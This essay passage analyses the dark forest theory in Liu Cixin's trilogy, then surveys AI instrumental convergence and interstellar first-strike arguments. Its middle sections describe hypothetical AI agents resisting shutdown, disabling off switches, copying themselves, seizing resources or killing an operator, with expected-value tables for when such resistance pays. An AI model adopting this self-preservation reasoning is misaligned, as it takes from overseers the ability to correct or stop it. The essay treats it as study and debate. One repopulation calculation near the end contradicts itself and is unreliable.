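A formal reconstruction called *Dark Forest Theory* shows that the two axioms by themselves lead at most to pressure towards conflict, which civilizations might still manage by trading, agreeing on borders or deterring each other. The second axiom matters less than one might expect, because two civilizations with unlimited matter would still have reason to fear each other if a single blow could destroy either of them. Growth explains why civilizations that start far apart would ever get in each other's way.

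The derivation relies on reasoning alone, not selection, but the reasons for hiding and shooting depend on what other civilizations do. If nobody shot at strangers, a civilization would lose little by showing itself. Luo Ji is therefore describing an equilibrium, and there may be another one, as in Schelling's game.

### The Trisolarans want a home

The first alien decision in the trilogy has little to do with this argument. The Trisolarans send their fleet to escape their three suns, which burn or freeze them without warning (Song, 2015). They would want Earth even if they were certain that all humans were kind. In Hobbes's terms, their motive is competition rather than distrust. They also depart from Luo Ji's rule, since a civilization that cared only about removing a threat would try to destroy Earth from a distance, whereas the Trisolarans set out on a four-century voyage to take it intact.

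The Trisolarans become suspicious after their fleet has left. Human technology is advancing so fast that the defenders may be stronger than the invaders by the time the fleet arrives. The Trisolarans respond with sophons, proton-sized computers that travel ahead of the fleet, spy on everything humans do and ruin their physics experiments. This is an example of step 4, which the Trisolarans reach by reasoning well before Luo Ji thinks of it.

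Selection may have shaped the Trisolarans too, because they descend from the survivors of some two hundred catastrophes. Their suns caused these catastrophes, not rivals, so selection would have favoured societies that could store and ration food and obey orders, and perhaps the harsh dictatorship that Liu describes. It is less clear why it would have favoured any particular way of treating aliens, since the Trisolarans had never met any.

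### Minds that cannot hide

Trisolaran brains give off thoughts as electromagnetic waves, including light, which others can read from a distance, so thinking and speaking are the same thing to them. This difference from humans bears directly on step 3. The Trisolarans discover it while talking with Mike Evans, a leader of the humans who have sided with them.

Evans tells a Trisolaran a story in which a wolf eats a grandmother, puts on her clothes and persuades her grandchildren to open the door. The Trisolaran can't understand why the children let the wolf in, since they must have known it wanted to eat them if it communicated with them. Evans realises that his masters cannot lie to each other's faces and have never had to plan around someone who might. At first the Trisolaran pities humans for needing organs of speech, which it regards as a biological weakness. After going away to think,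 it admits that Evans was right. A little later it writes, "I am afraid of you," and Evans never hears from Trisolaris again.

Two Trisolarans in the same room could not form a chain of suspicion, because each would see what the other intended and what the other thought of it. So intelligence and a will to survive aren't enough to produce the chain. It also requires the ability to keep thoughts private, or enough distance to hide them. The Trisolarans do face it when they deal with civilizations around other stars, because a text message contains only what the sender chose to write.

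Luo Ji says that people on Earth can settle their suspicions by talking. But Evans's listener becomes suspicious through talking, because it learns from the conversation that humans can deceive. The United Nations then appoints four people called Wallfacers, including Luo Ji, to devise secret defence plans in their heads, where the sophons can't see them. In response, the Trisolarans' human allies assign people to work out the plans. By *Death's End* the Trisolarans have learned to deceive humans, and they prepare an attack during years of friendly cultural exchange. The two species do become more alike in this respect, but one has learned from the other, so it isn't convergence in the sense of two independent origins.

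### Luo Ji's test

Luo Ji tests his theory by using the Sun to amplify a radio signal, as Ye once did. He broadcasts the position of a harmless star about 50 light years away and goes into hibernation. The signal takes about 50 years to reach the star, and the light from any explosion would take another 50 to come back. After he wakes up, nearly two centuries later, astronomers find that something has destroyed the star. According to SuperSummary's guide to the novel, people who had dismissed him now hail him as an angel of justice.

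Luo Ji's broadcast is a good test in one way, since he predicted an event that someone who believed in an empty or friendly galaxy would not have expected. But a single attacker is enough to destroy a star. Suppose 5,000 civilizations hear the broadcast and each has a one in a thousand chance of being the kind that attacks. The chance that at least one attacks is more than 99 per cent, although nearly all of them are peaceful. The star's destruction is therefore much stronger evidence that civilizations should hide than that they all attack.

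Luo Ji also never learns who destroyed the star or why. The attackers may have reasoned as he did, inherited a habit of attacking from ancestors who survived because of it, or even followed a religion that requires it.

### The Battle of Darkness

The clearest case of separate minds reaching the same plan involves only humans. A single Trisolaran probe destroys almost all of Earth's space fleet. Five warships are away from the battle because an officer named Zhang Beihai stole one to save some remnant of humanity and the other four chased him. Their crews agree to form a new society called Starship Earth. Then the officers realize they don't have enough fuel and parts to get all five ships to another star. One ship might make it if it took the others' fuel and parts.

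The people on each ship reach the same conclusion without consulting the other crews: "Some people must die, or everyone will die." Zhang Beihai prepares to fire, but another ship fires a few seconds earlier and kills him. He dies smiling because he believes humanity will continue through whoever survives. The crew of a third ship, *Blue Space*, have put on spacesuits and pumped the air out of their ship, so the pressure waves from the bombs don't kill them. They shoot back and become the only survivors. On the far side of the solar system, two more ships have escaped from the fleet's defeat, and one of them, *Bronze Age*, destroys the other.

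Reasoning explains most of the similarity in the commanders' behavior. They have never been in this position before, and they reach the same answer within a short time. But they belong to one species and have served in the same fleets, so their agreement is weak evidence about what an alien would do. Selection explains the rest. Several crews might have hesitated for longer than Zhang Beihai did, but nobody will ever know, because both surviving crews killed other crews.

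The battle fits Luo Ji's second axiom better than it fits the chain of suspicion, which he uses it to illustrate. The crews could talk to each other and had just founded a society together. If their calculations were right, complete trust would not have helped, because they would all have died when the fuel ran out. Unlike the players in Schelling's game, they could not have done better by keeping the peace.

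People on Earth do not accept the reasoning. They trick *Bronze Age* into coming home and put its crew on trial. One of its officers tells the court that humans lost in space need only five minutes to reach totalitarianism. The judges and the accused share a biology, a history and a legal code, and differ mainly in where they were and what supplies they had left. Within the fiction, this is good evidence that circumstances can outweigh character.

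### Singer

In *Death's End* Liu shows an attack from the attacker's side. Singer is a minor worker on a ship from a much older and stronger civilization. His job is to look through the positions that other civilizations have exposed and "cleanse" them, and he sings to himself as he works. He attacks the solar system with a dual vector foil, a thin sheet that collapses three-dimensional space into two dimensions. It flattens the Sun, the planets and nearly all of humanity into an enormous picture.

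Singer believes that every living thing has a cleansing gene and that destroying others is an instinct. He does not wonder what humans think of him, but he does consider which weapon to use. He picks the foil because people could shelter from a simpler weapon behind the giant planets.

That explanation requires a long history in which other kinds of civilization died out, and Liu supplies one. The universe began with eleven dimensions, and warring civilizations have reduced it to three with weapons like Singer's. Yet the instinct does not protect Singer's people from each other. They are at war with their own colonies and are preparing to live in two dimensions themselves in case they lose.

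### The warning, and the reply

The trilogy also contains a good deal of restraint, beginning with the first contact. Ye's message reaches a Trisolaran who works alone at a listening post. He calls himself a pacifist and sends back a warning: "Do not answer!" As long as Earth stays silent, his people won't be able to find it. He knows the warning may deprive them of a new home, but he sends it out of pity for a world he has never seen.

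The Trisolaran listener comes from a society that has had to put survival first through two hundred cycles of destruction, yet he puts strangers ahead of his civilization's need for land. Ye is just as hard to fit into the axioms. She reads his warning and replies anyway, inviting an invasion of her own planet, because she watched Red Guards kill her father during the Cultural Revolution and no longer thinks humanity can solve its own problems.

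So it is misleading to say in this case that a civilization chose. Ye's first axiom makes survival every civilization's overriding need, but individuals with a transmitter may put other needs first. Hiding works only if nobody breaks the policy, which is harder to ensure as more people own radio equipment. Restraint has a similar weakness, because one frightened officer with a weapon can end it.

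### Peace by threat

Once Luo Ji knows that other civilizations will destroy any star whose position they learn, he can blackmail Trisolaris. He arranges nuclear bombs in space so that their explosions would broadcast Trisolaris's position to the galaxy. This would also reveal Earth's position, since the two are neighbours. The Trisolarans turn their fleet aside, and several decades of peace follow.

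For those decades, two civilizations that know about each other and can each bring about the other's destruction do not attack. Luo Ji had ruled out everything except striking in step 7, but he has now found an alternative. It works partly because the sophons let the two sides talk without delay. It also depends on other civilizations shooting at exposed stars, so in this case the danger from the dark forest keeps the two sides from attacking each other.

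The threat works only if the Trisolarans believe it. Luo Ji holds the trigger first, as Swordholder, and the Trisolarans put his degree of deterrence at about 90 per cent after studying him. When he retires, the public chooses Cheng Xin, a kind-hearted engineer whom the Trisolarans rate at about 10 per cent. The Trisolarans attack as soon as she takes over, and she can't bring herself to press the button.

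If these figures are the chance of a broadcast, and Trisolaris gains *G* by taking Earth and loses *L* if anyone broadcasts its position, then attacking Luo Ji is worthwhile on average only if *G* is more than nine times *L*. Attacking Cheng Xin is worthwhile if *G* is more than one ninth of *L*. The weapons, the distance between the planets and everyone's wish to survive are the same on both days. The Trisolarans change from peace to war because of Cheng Xin's character, which Luo Ji's theory of identical points leaves out.

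After the peace fails, the crews of *Blue Space* and another ship, who are still in deep space, make the broadcast themselves. An unknown civilization then destroys Trisolaris. The invaders abandon Earth, which now has to expect to be destroyed too.

### A safety notice

Before they leave, the Trisolarans tell humans that humanity could show the universe it is harmless by slowing light around the solar system so much that nothing would ever get out. Whitman Cobb compares this "cosmic safety notice" to what political scientists call a costly signal, an act that is believable because someone with bad intentions would not be willing to make the sacrifice it requires. The barrier would also protect the people inside.

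If the notice works, no one has to solve the chain of suspicion. Outsiders would still not know what humans intend or what humans think of them, but this would no longer matter because humans could not reach them. The barrier also answers the worry about a technological explosion, provided no later invention can break it. A civilization that wants only to survive would then have a peaceful option that step 7 overlooks.

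The barrier is an option for civilizations willing to stop growing. Humans would have to give up the rest of the universe forever, which conflicts with the second axiom. Singer's foil arrives before they have built the barrier, so the story leaves open whether a hunter would have passed them by.

### Returning the matter

The last appeal comes near the end of the universe. Some civilizations have escaped its decline by building small private universes, and Cheng Xin is living in one with two companions. They receive a broadcast in more than a million languages. The senders explain that the private universes have taken so much matter from the main one that it will expand and go cold forever instead of collapsing and starting again. They ask everyone to return the matter they took.

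Each civilization is better off keeping its refuge if the others return theirs, and a single refuge will probably make no difference. By Luo Ji's logic, every civilization should keep its refuge. Cheng Xin and her companions return theirs anyway, leaving behind only a few kilograms, including a glass ball with a fish in it. Liu doesn't reveal whether enough of the others do the same.

It is also odd that the broadcast's senders address more than a million peoples and don't seem afraid to draw attention to themselves, perhaps because there is so little left to fight over. And the amount of matter in the main universe turns out not to be constant, since civilizations have found a way to carry it out of that universe.

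### What Liu believes

*Discover*'s *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism* quotes at length from Liu's postscript to the American edition of *The Three-Body Problem*. Liu finds it strange that humans have wiped out other humans on other continents without a thought, yet expect any beings among the stars to obey a universal moral code. He would like people to show each other the kindness they extend to aliens. Outside the solar system, he recommends that we "attribute the worst of intentions to any Others" who might exist, because he considers this the most responsible course for a civilization as fragile as ours.

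This is advice about risk, and one can follow it without believing the dark forest is real or even likely. It also covers only the first half of Luo Ji's conclusion, since Liu asks for vigilance but doesn't propose that humans destroy anybody.

He means the advice seriously. When a reporter asked him about China's next five-year plan, he said the country should prepare for aliens, and people took it as a joke. "It's not a joke," he told Yang (2015), in *My life as an earth-bound alien*. He thought governments should assign a few people to long-term research on the subject, which would not cost much. He argued that other disasters usually come with some warning, but an alien ship could arrive tomorrow.

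He is more relaxed about the theory itself. His interpreter, Wang, recounts in *Sci-Fi Phenom Liu Cixin on Fame, Morality and the Future* that during Liu's 2018 tour of Germany, a bookseller asked him whether the trilogy's universe was a game of the mind rather than his view of the world. Liu said that "game" was a very accurate word. He similarly told Plotz, in *To Reach the Pure Realm of the Imaginary*, that other people may look for truth in a philosophical idea, while he asks whether there is a story in it. He has also written about quite different universes. In his earlier story *The Village Teacher*, powerful aliens spare the Earth because some children in a poor Chinese village can recite Newton's laws.

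One piece of evidence suggests that the idea is a deeper part of Liu's thinking. Kun reports in *But Some of Us Are Looking at the Stars* that in the early 1990s Liu wrote a program that treated each civilization as a single point. He put up to 350,000 of them within a radius of 100,000 light years, and his computer calculated for hours how they would develop. Kun calls the program's conclusion somewhat naive but thinks that it shaped Liu's view of the world. The program may at least be the source of Ye's idea of civilizations as points. But it can't show whether real civilizations behave like points, because it leaves out everything else about them.

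Liu's view of morality supports part of the theory. He told his German audience that morality changes with the natural, technological and social environment, and that a morality that never changed would amount to self-destruction. In *Chinese Literature and Apocalyptic SF* (2016), an essay for the magazine *Reactor*, he describes the end of the world as a laboratory for such changes. Cheng Xin stands for the values that most people today consider right, and he put her in a universe where acting on them does terrible harm. But Liu chose that universe, so her story shows that we can imagine conditions in which compassion is fatal, without establishing whether we live in them.

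### Realism among the stars

In *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, Zhang (2024) describes the theory as an interstellar version of neorealism, the school of international relations associated with the American scholar Kenneth Waltz. Neorealists start from the fact that no government stands above states, and assume that every state wants to survive and can't be sure what the others intend. They try to explain a state's behaviour mainly by its position among the others, rather than by its constitution or moral ideas. Zhang thinks Luo Ji's description of the civilizations in his theory, "they're all identical", could have come from a textbook.

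The comparison with neorealism is fair, but Liu's version is much more extreme. Waltz thought that nuclear deterrence could keep states at peace. States also know a great deal about each other, and few can destroy a rival in one strike without fear of retaliation. Liu has to change all of this, because neorealism alone doesn't predict that a state will attack every other state it can find.

Whitman Cobb reads the novels as a guide to Chinese strategic thought, but with some caution, because one novelist can't represent a culture. The Wallfacer and Swordholder roles each give one person enormous power, which Whitman Cobb connects with Chinese ideas of leadership. Liu hardly recommends this arrangement, though. The public comes to regard three of the four Wallfacers as traitors or war criminals, and the Swordholder system collapses because it depends entirely on one person.

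Liu rejects political readings. "The whole point is to escape the real world!" he said when asked about them in *The New Yorker*'s *Liu Cixin's War of the Worlds* (2019). *Liu Cixin dissects the popularity of his epic work* (Yang, 2025) reports a speech he gave ten years after the trilogy's international publication, in which he denied that foreigners liked it for its perspective on China. Readers have still drawn real-world parallels, and he noted in *The Worst of All Possible Universes* that internet entrepreneurs took the dark forest as a picture of competition between Chinese web companies.

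### The charge of social Darwinism

Zhang is more worried about another group of readers, the Chinese techno-nationalists known online as the "industrial party". They believe that advanced nations will always threaten backward ones and that moral scruples are a luxury, and they treat the trilogy as a parable. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the official account of the Communist Youth League compared Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States, and more than 80,000 people voted for its answer. Many of these readers despise Cheng Xin and use her name against feminists and liberals. One columnist likened the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik to Thomas Wade, a ruthless character whom the Trisolarans rate at 100 per cent for deterrence.

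Zhang accepts that an author can't control such uses, that Liu would probably find this one disturbing, and that the novels do not endorse totalitarianism. But Zhang objects that Liu built a story in which morality and democracy repeatedly lead to destruction while ruthlessness and autocracy lead to survival. Liu also associates morality and democracy with women. Under Luo Ji's deterrence, society grows peaceful, the men become "feminised", and the public then chooses Cheng Xin as his successor.

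Liu's own remarks give Zhang some support. He has called Cheng Xin selfish for keeping her conscience clean while humanity suffers the consequences. In a public discussion in 2007, he asked the historian Jiang Xiaoyuan to imagine that the two of them and the woman chairing the event were the last people alive, and that the men could survive only by eating her. Jiang said he wouldn't do it. Liu replied that this was irresponsible, because only inhumanity now would give humanity a chance of being reborn.

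Much of this criticism is hard to answer. The plot punishes Cheng Xin's mercy twice, first when deterrence fails and again after she stops Wade from defying a ban on research into light-speed ships, and almost nobody can escape when the foil arrives. A novelist who wanted to test our values fairly might have let them succeed sometimes. Song defends her differently, as someone who makes a moral choice in an immoral universe and keeps a record of humanity for the next universe. This defense makes her admirable but doesn't show that her choices work.

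The nationalist reading is weaker, because the text contradicts it. Luo Ji says that the chain of suspicion doesn't appear on Earth, because people there are similar and close enough to talk. Anyone who uses his theory to explain relations between China and the United States has to ignore his reason for limiting it to space.

In *Death's End*, ruthless competition has left even the winners worse off. The first civilizations lived in a paradise of eleven dimensions, but their fighting has reduced it to three and will soon reduce it to two. This also conflicts with social Darwinism, whose proponents tend to claim that such competition improves the survivors, or at least the world they inherit.

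## Why almost any goal might require survival and resources (2008 to 2019)

Ye Wenjie's first axiom makes survival the primary need of every civilization, but nobody in the trilogy explains where this need comes from. In 2008, the year *The Dark Forest* came out, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published an explanation that works even for an agent that doesn't care about survival for its own sake. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which he had put online in 2007, he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be there unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

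Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Nobody gives it an instinct to defend itself or a desire for money. For each drive, he argues that the robot would win fewer games without it.

### What a chess robot stands to lose

If the robot finds a faster way to search for good moves, it only has to make the change once to play better in every later game, so it has reason to improve itself early. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture given in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro considers whether designers could prevent this by blocking the robot's access to its own code. He expects a capable robot to look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building a second machine to run the better program.

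Self-improvement also means removing inconsistencies. Omohundro imagines someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person could waste time and fuel driving in circles forever, and others could profit from the mistake. Competition in markets and evolution tends to remove such flaws, but only those that competitors already exploit. A machine that examines its own design can look for the rest, so Omohundro expects reasoning to push machines further towards a common design than selection would.

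The robot also has reason to protect its goal, because it judges any proposed change by the goal it has now. If someone wants to make it care about checkers as well, it can foresee that it would play less chess, so it will resist. There are exceptions, one of which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent may gain by adopting a goal of retaliating at any cost and letting its opponent see that it has done so. A Swordholder who could do this would easily have deterred the Trisolarans. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that a defeated military system would rather accept partly altered goals than be destroyed, since some of its original goals would survive.

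Self-protection follows in the same way, because a robot can't win chess games once someone unplugs it. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. It also has reason to keep copies of itself elsewhere, so that a single accident can't stop it from playing. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained this point to friends, although people in some lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at Omohundro.

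Finally, more computing power would help the robot find better moves, and money would buy it chess books and lessons. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and energy. Resources are worth more if the robot gets them early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that others already have. He compares such a robot to a paranoid human sociopath obsessed with chess, and recommends giving machines cooperative goals and building laws and enforcement around them.

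All this assumes a machine that can foresee what would happen if someone unplugged it or took its resources. An ordinary chess program, however strong, can't foresee this because it considers only positions on the board.

### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and stated it more carefully. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that several instrumental goals are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file their tax returns, whatever their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

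He lists five of these goals and gives circumstances in which each loses its value:

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | Exact copies could do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goals unchanged | Its future self will pursue whatever goals it has then | Others will deal only with an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises |
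| Better thinking and more knowledge | It will make better decisions | It can get good advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | It can do more with the same materials | Developing and learning the technology costs too much |
| Resources | Advanced technology can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose | Rivals already hold them |

One of his examples for the third row is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

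The list matters partly because intelligent beings may not all come to want the same admirable things. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be very skilled in this sense and use all of that skill to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

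Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine might not see that its goal was pointless or wrong. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. This may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be a superb planner without whatever is needed to understand them.

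The thesis has small exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, not how often each kind will occur.

If we had only the orthogonality thesis to go on, knowing that a stranger was intelligent would tell us almost nothing about what it would do. Instrumental convergence makes some prediction possible, because agents need the same means however much their final goals differ. This shared need can also cause conflict between agents whose final goals don't clash. A machine that counts sand and a machine that calculates the digits of pi have compatible goals, but each could use the other's computers.

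Bostrom points out that an evolved alien would probably care about things like food, injury and its offspring, and perhaps about its reputation if it were social. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Evolved species may share some final goals as well as the means to them, because selection produced all of these species. But the brooding octopus shows that survival need not come first among those goals.

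### A robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, makes the same argument with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to stay alive. How strong that reason is depends on the circumstances.

Suppose a robot values fetching one cup of coffee at 1 and cares about nothing else. There is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.70. If it disables the switch, it is sure to deliver the coffee, but the effort reduces the value by 0.05, to 0.95. So it disables the switch, although it places no value on its own existence.

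The robot should protect itself whenever the chance of interruption, multiplied by what it would lose, is greater than the cost of preventing it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, treats the human power to override a machine in this way, as a discount on almost any goal that the machine regards as settled. The discount gives the machine a reason to act only if it has some way of avoiding the override that is worth the cost. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the robot's choice:

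| | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Disabling the switch costs 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| The task takes five minutes, not an hour | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Obeying a stop order is worth 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

In the second row, the cost is greater than the 0.3 that the robot expects to lose. The third row assumes that the original risk was spread evenly over an hour. Over five minutes the risk is only about 0.03, and disabling the switch isn't worthwhile for any task shorter than about nine minutes. But if the robot expects to fetch a hundred cups and would lose them all if someone switched it off now, its expected loss is 30 instead of 0.3, and it would give up far more to keep running.

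In the last row, the robot can also do well by obeying an order to stop. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 0.7 chance of delivering the coffee and a 0.3 chance of obeying an order worth 0.9. But the value of obeying has to be chosen carefully. If it is below about 0.83, the robot goes back to disabling the switch. If it is 1.2, the robot can expect 1.06 by doing its job, but 1.15 if it gives up 0.05 to provoke someone into stopping it.

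*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proved that this problem is general. If the agent values obeying a stop order too little, it will use resources to prevent the order, and if it values obeying too much, it will use resources to bring the order about, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent has no reason to interfere, however easy that would be, only if it values obeying the order and continuing without one equally. Even then, it may not ensure that any machines it builds also obey stop orders.

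A machine whose only goal is to be switched off is at the far end of this scale. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) recommends building such machines as a safety measure. Survival is useful to a machine of this kind only until it can get itself switched off.

In all these cases the robot learns nothing from being stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues instead gave the robot the goal of doing whatever is good for its owner, and left it unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.8 chance that coffee would benefit her by 1 and a 0.2 chance that it would harm her by 2. If it disables the switch and fetches the coffee, it can expect 0.4. If it waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, she will stop it only when the coffee would do harm, so it can expect 0.8 and has a reason to keep the switch working.

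The robot's willingness to wait depends on her judgment. With these numbers, if she chooses wrongly more than one time in three, the robot again does better by ignoring her. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

### Does the wish to survive come from evolution?

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador thought that people who feared such machines were confusing intelligence with instinct. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), they argued that animals want to survive because natural selection built that desire into even the simplest of them. Intelligence evolved later as another aid to survival, and it doesn't create a wish to dominate any more than horns do. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever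 goals we give them.

LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. The males of both species sometimes fight over females, which suggests to them that the desire for dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

LeCun and Zador are close to accepting the orthogonality thesis when they write that intelligence can serve any goal. Their argument works well against the view that a machine will value survival for its own sake simply because it is intelligent. But Omohundro had derived self-protection from the goal of playing chess, without assuming a survival instinct. The animal examples don't count against him either, because a solitary orangutan still avoids leopards even though it has little to gain from ruling other orangutans.

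When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, according to the discussion reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk that the human will switch it off, the robot's best policy includes pressing the button. Russell noted that he had put no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct into the model.

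Zador asked why this would be the best policy, since real humans might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If the robot was powerful enough to withstand that, he said, it could put a force field around its switch and leave everyone alive. Russell answered that he was describing the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

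Russell and Zador made different assumptions about what the robot would lose by acting. It loses nothing by pressing Russell's button, so even a tiny risk justifies pressing it. Zador pointed out that it would lose a lot by attacking people, as in the second row of the table for the coffee example. This is a good objection to the claim that the robot will kill, but Zador's robot with the force field is still protecting itself.

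LeCun replied that the robot's wish to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a robot with one cup to fetch, as long as it's sure that it has succeeded. Bostrom had described a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, after making them, keeps gathering resources so that it can count the paperclips again and again. Each count makes it very slightly more certain that there are 32, but the gain soon becomes so small that almost any disadvantage of staying switched on would be enough to stop it.

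LeCun also thought designers would have to be remarkably stupid to build a very powerful machine with an open-ended goal and no safeguards. If something went wrong, he thought, they could always correct the goal. Russell gave Facebook itself as a counterexample, because it had once tried to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that the company had noticed the bad effects and changed the goal, which showed that such mistakes could be corrected. Russell thought the case showed that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong goal, and he was glad this one could still be changed. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not take the remaining risk.

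By this stage the argument was mostly about engineering. LeCun told Bengio that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complains that nobody discussed the probability that seeking power is the best policy, given what we know about a machine's surroundings and likely goals. Mathematicians and philosophers have since worked on that question, and Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much.

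LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. That objection is out of date. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, points out that language models now work with files, email and programming tools on multi-step tasks, so researchers can test whether the models protect themselves.

Both sides still appeal to evolution. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the World Economic Forum that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate", and that four billion years of evolution had shown this. LeCun and Zador's version still leaves reason to worry about aliens. *The Selfish Machine* summarizes the optimists' case as the view that evolved minds from a distant galaxy might threaten us, even though machines we build would not.

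### Two routes to a dangerous neighbour

Liu assumes that civilizations want to survive, and conflict follows when they have rivals. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive, even without rivals. Luo Ji's civilization would have nobody to hide from if it were alone in the universe, but a chess robot would still have reason to protect itself from meteorites and collect materials.

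The derived need for survival applies to more kinds of agent than Liu's axiom, but it is weaker. An agent that wants to survive only for the sake of another goal will give up its life when that serves the goal better. In the trilogy, Cheng Xin and her companions give up their private universe because they care what happens to the larger one. Their choice is much easier to explain if survival is usually a means to other goals than if it always comes first.

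Instrumental convergence also supports the claim that civilizations grow, which Luo Ji assumes. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without serious rivals would have reason to send self-copying probes in every direction even if it cared only about its home planet, because it could use the extra matter for computers and defences. Once it had designed a working probe, further growth would take very little extra effort.

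But this makes it harder to explain why the universe would look empty. Luo Ji's civilizations stay hidden, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence converts everything it can reach, which could be hard to hide. A civilization in the dark forest would have to choose between gathering resources and keeping its position secret, and we can't tell from instrumental convergence which it would choose. Bostrom himself warned that other powerful agents, if there were any, would complicate his examples in ways nobody yet fully understood.

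A first strike doesn't follow from either starting point alone. Luo Ji had to add several premises to his axioms. Bostrom does write that a machine with a goal like calculating pi would often have reason to eliminate potential threats "if possible", and Omohundro's chess robot may kill the roboticist, who is standing next to the plug and has already tried to pull it. But before striking a stranger many light years away, an agent would have to estimate how likely the stranger is ever to attack, how well a strike would work and who might retaliate. As with the coffee robot, a strike makes sense only if it removes more expected harm than it causes.

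An agent can also protect itself without harming anyone, as Omohundro's robot does by keeping copies of itself in several places. A civilization spread over many planets would be similarly hard to destroy in a single attack, so it could wait, like Jervis's states, to see what a stranger did. Waiting would be riskier for a civilization with only one planet.

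## When two civilizations meet: is striking first rational? (2013 to 2026)

In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) argued that a civilization living on one planet, or only a few, has the strongest motive to attack its neighbours, because a single blow could destroy it and it can't find out in time what they intend. Even a spacecraft not built as a weapon could deliver that blow. At half the speed of light, a one-tonne craft carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. A civilization spread over many stars has less to fear, and it can take what it needs from asteroids without making enemies.

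Korhonen used the Cold War to examine whether a frightened civilization should strike first. In 1954 an American military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to bring on a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. The reasoning behind such plans was that if war has some chance of breaking out every year, it will eventually come, and a later war would be worse. But war is only inevitable if the yearly chance doesn't shrink too quickly. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance that war ever comes is less than 2 per cent.

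### Can an attacker escape a reply?

The American planners lost the argument, partly because no first strike could reliably stop the Soviet Union from hitting back. Korhonen thinks an interstellar attacker would have the same problem, because a civilization that could become dangerous could also retaliate. Destroying one that could never become dangerous would not make the attacker any safer, and the attacker would lose a possible trading partner.

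This argument has a gap, because a young civilization might be helpless today and dangerous in a thousand years. Luo Ji's idea of a technological explosion is a reason to strike in the meantime. Korhonen answers that the attacker would probably arrive too late. If the galaxy holds a million evenly spread civilizations, neighbours are about 200 light years apart. An attacker would be acting on news 200 years old, and its missiles would need at least another 200 years to arrive. With 100,000 civilizations, the total delay is nearly 900 years. An attacker could strike much earlier if it targeted every planet with life, but then it is hard to explain why humans are still here.

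The attacker also has to worry about survivors. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people, growing in number by 1 per cent a year, could repopulate the Earth to seven billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years (700 years requires about 2 per cent), but either is a short time for a civilization that attacked to make itself permanently safe. The survivors might prefer to hide, since a counterattack would draw attention to them. But they would know that someone out there destroys civilizations, which gives them a reason to strike back even if they don't want revenge.

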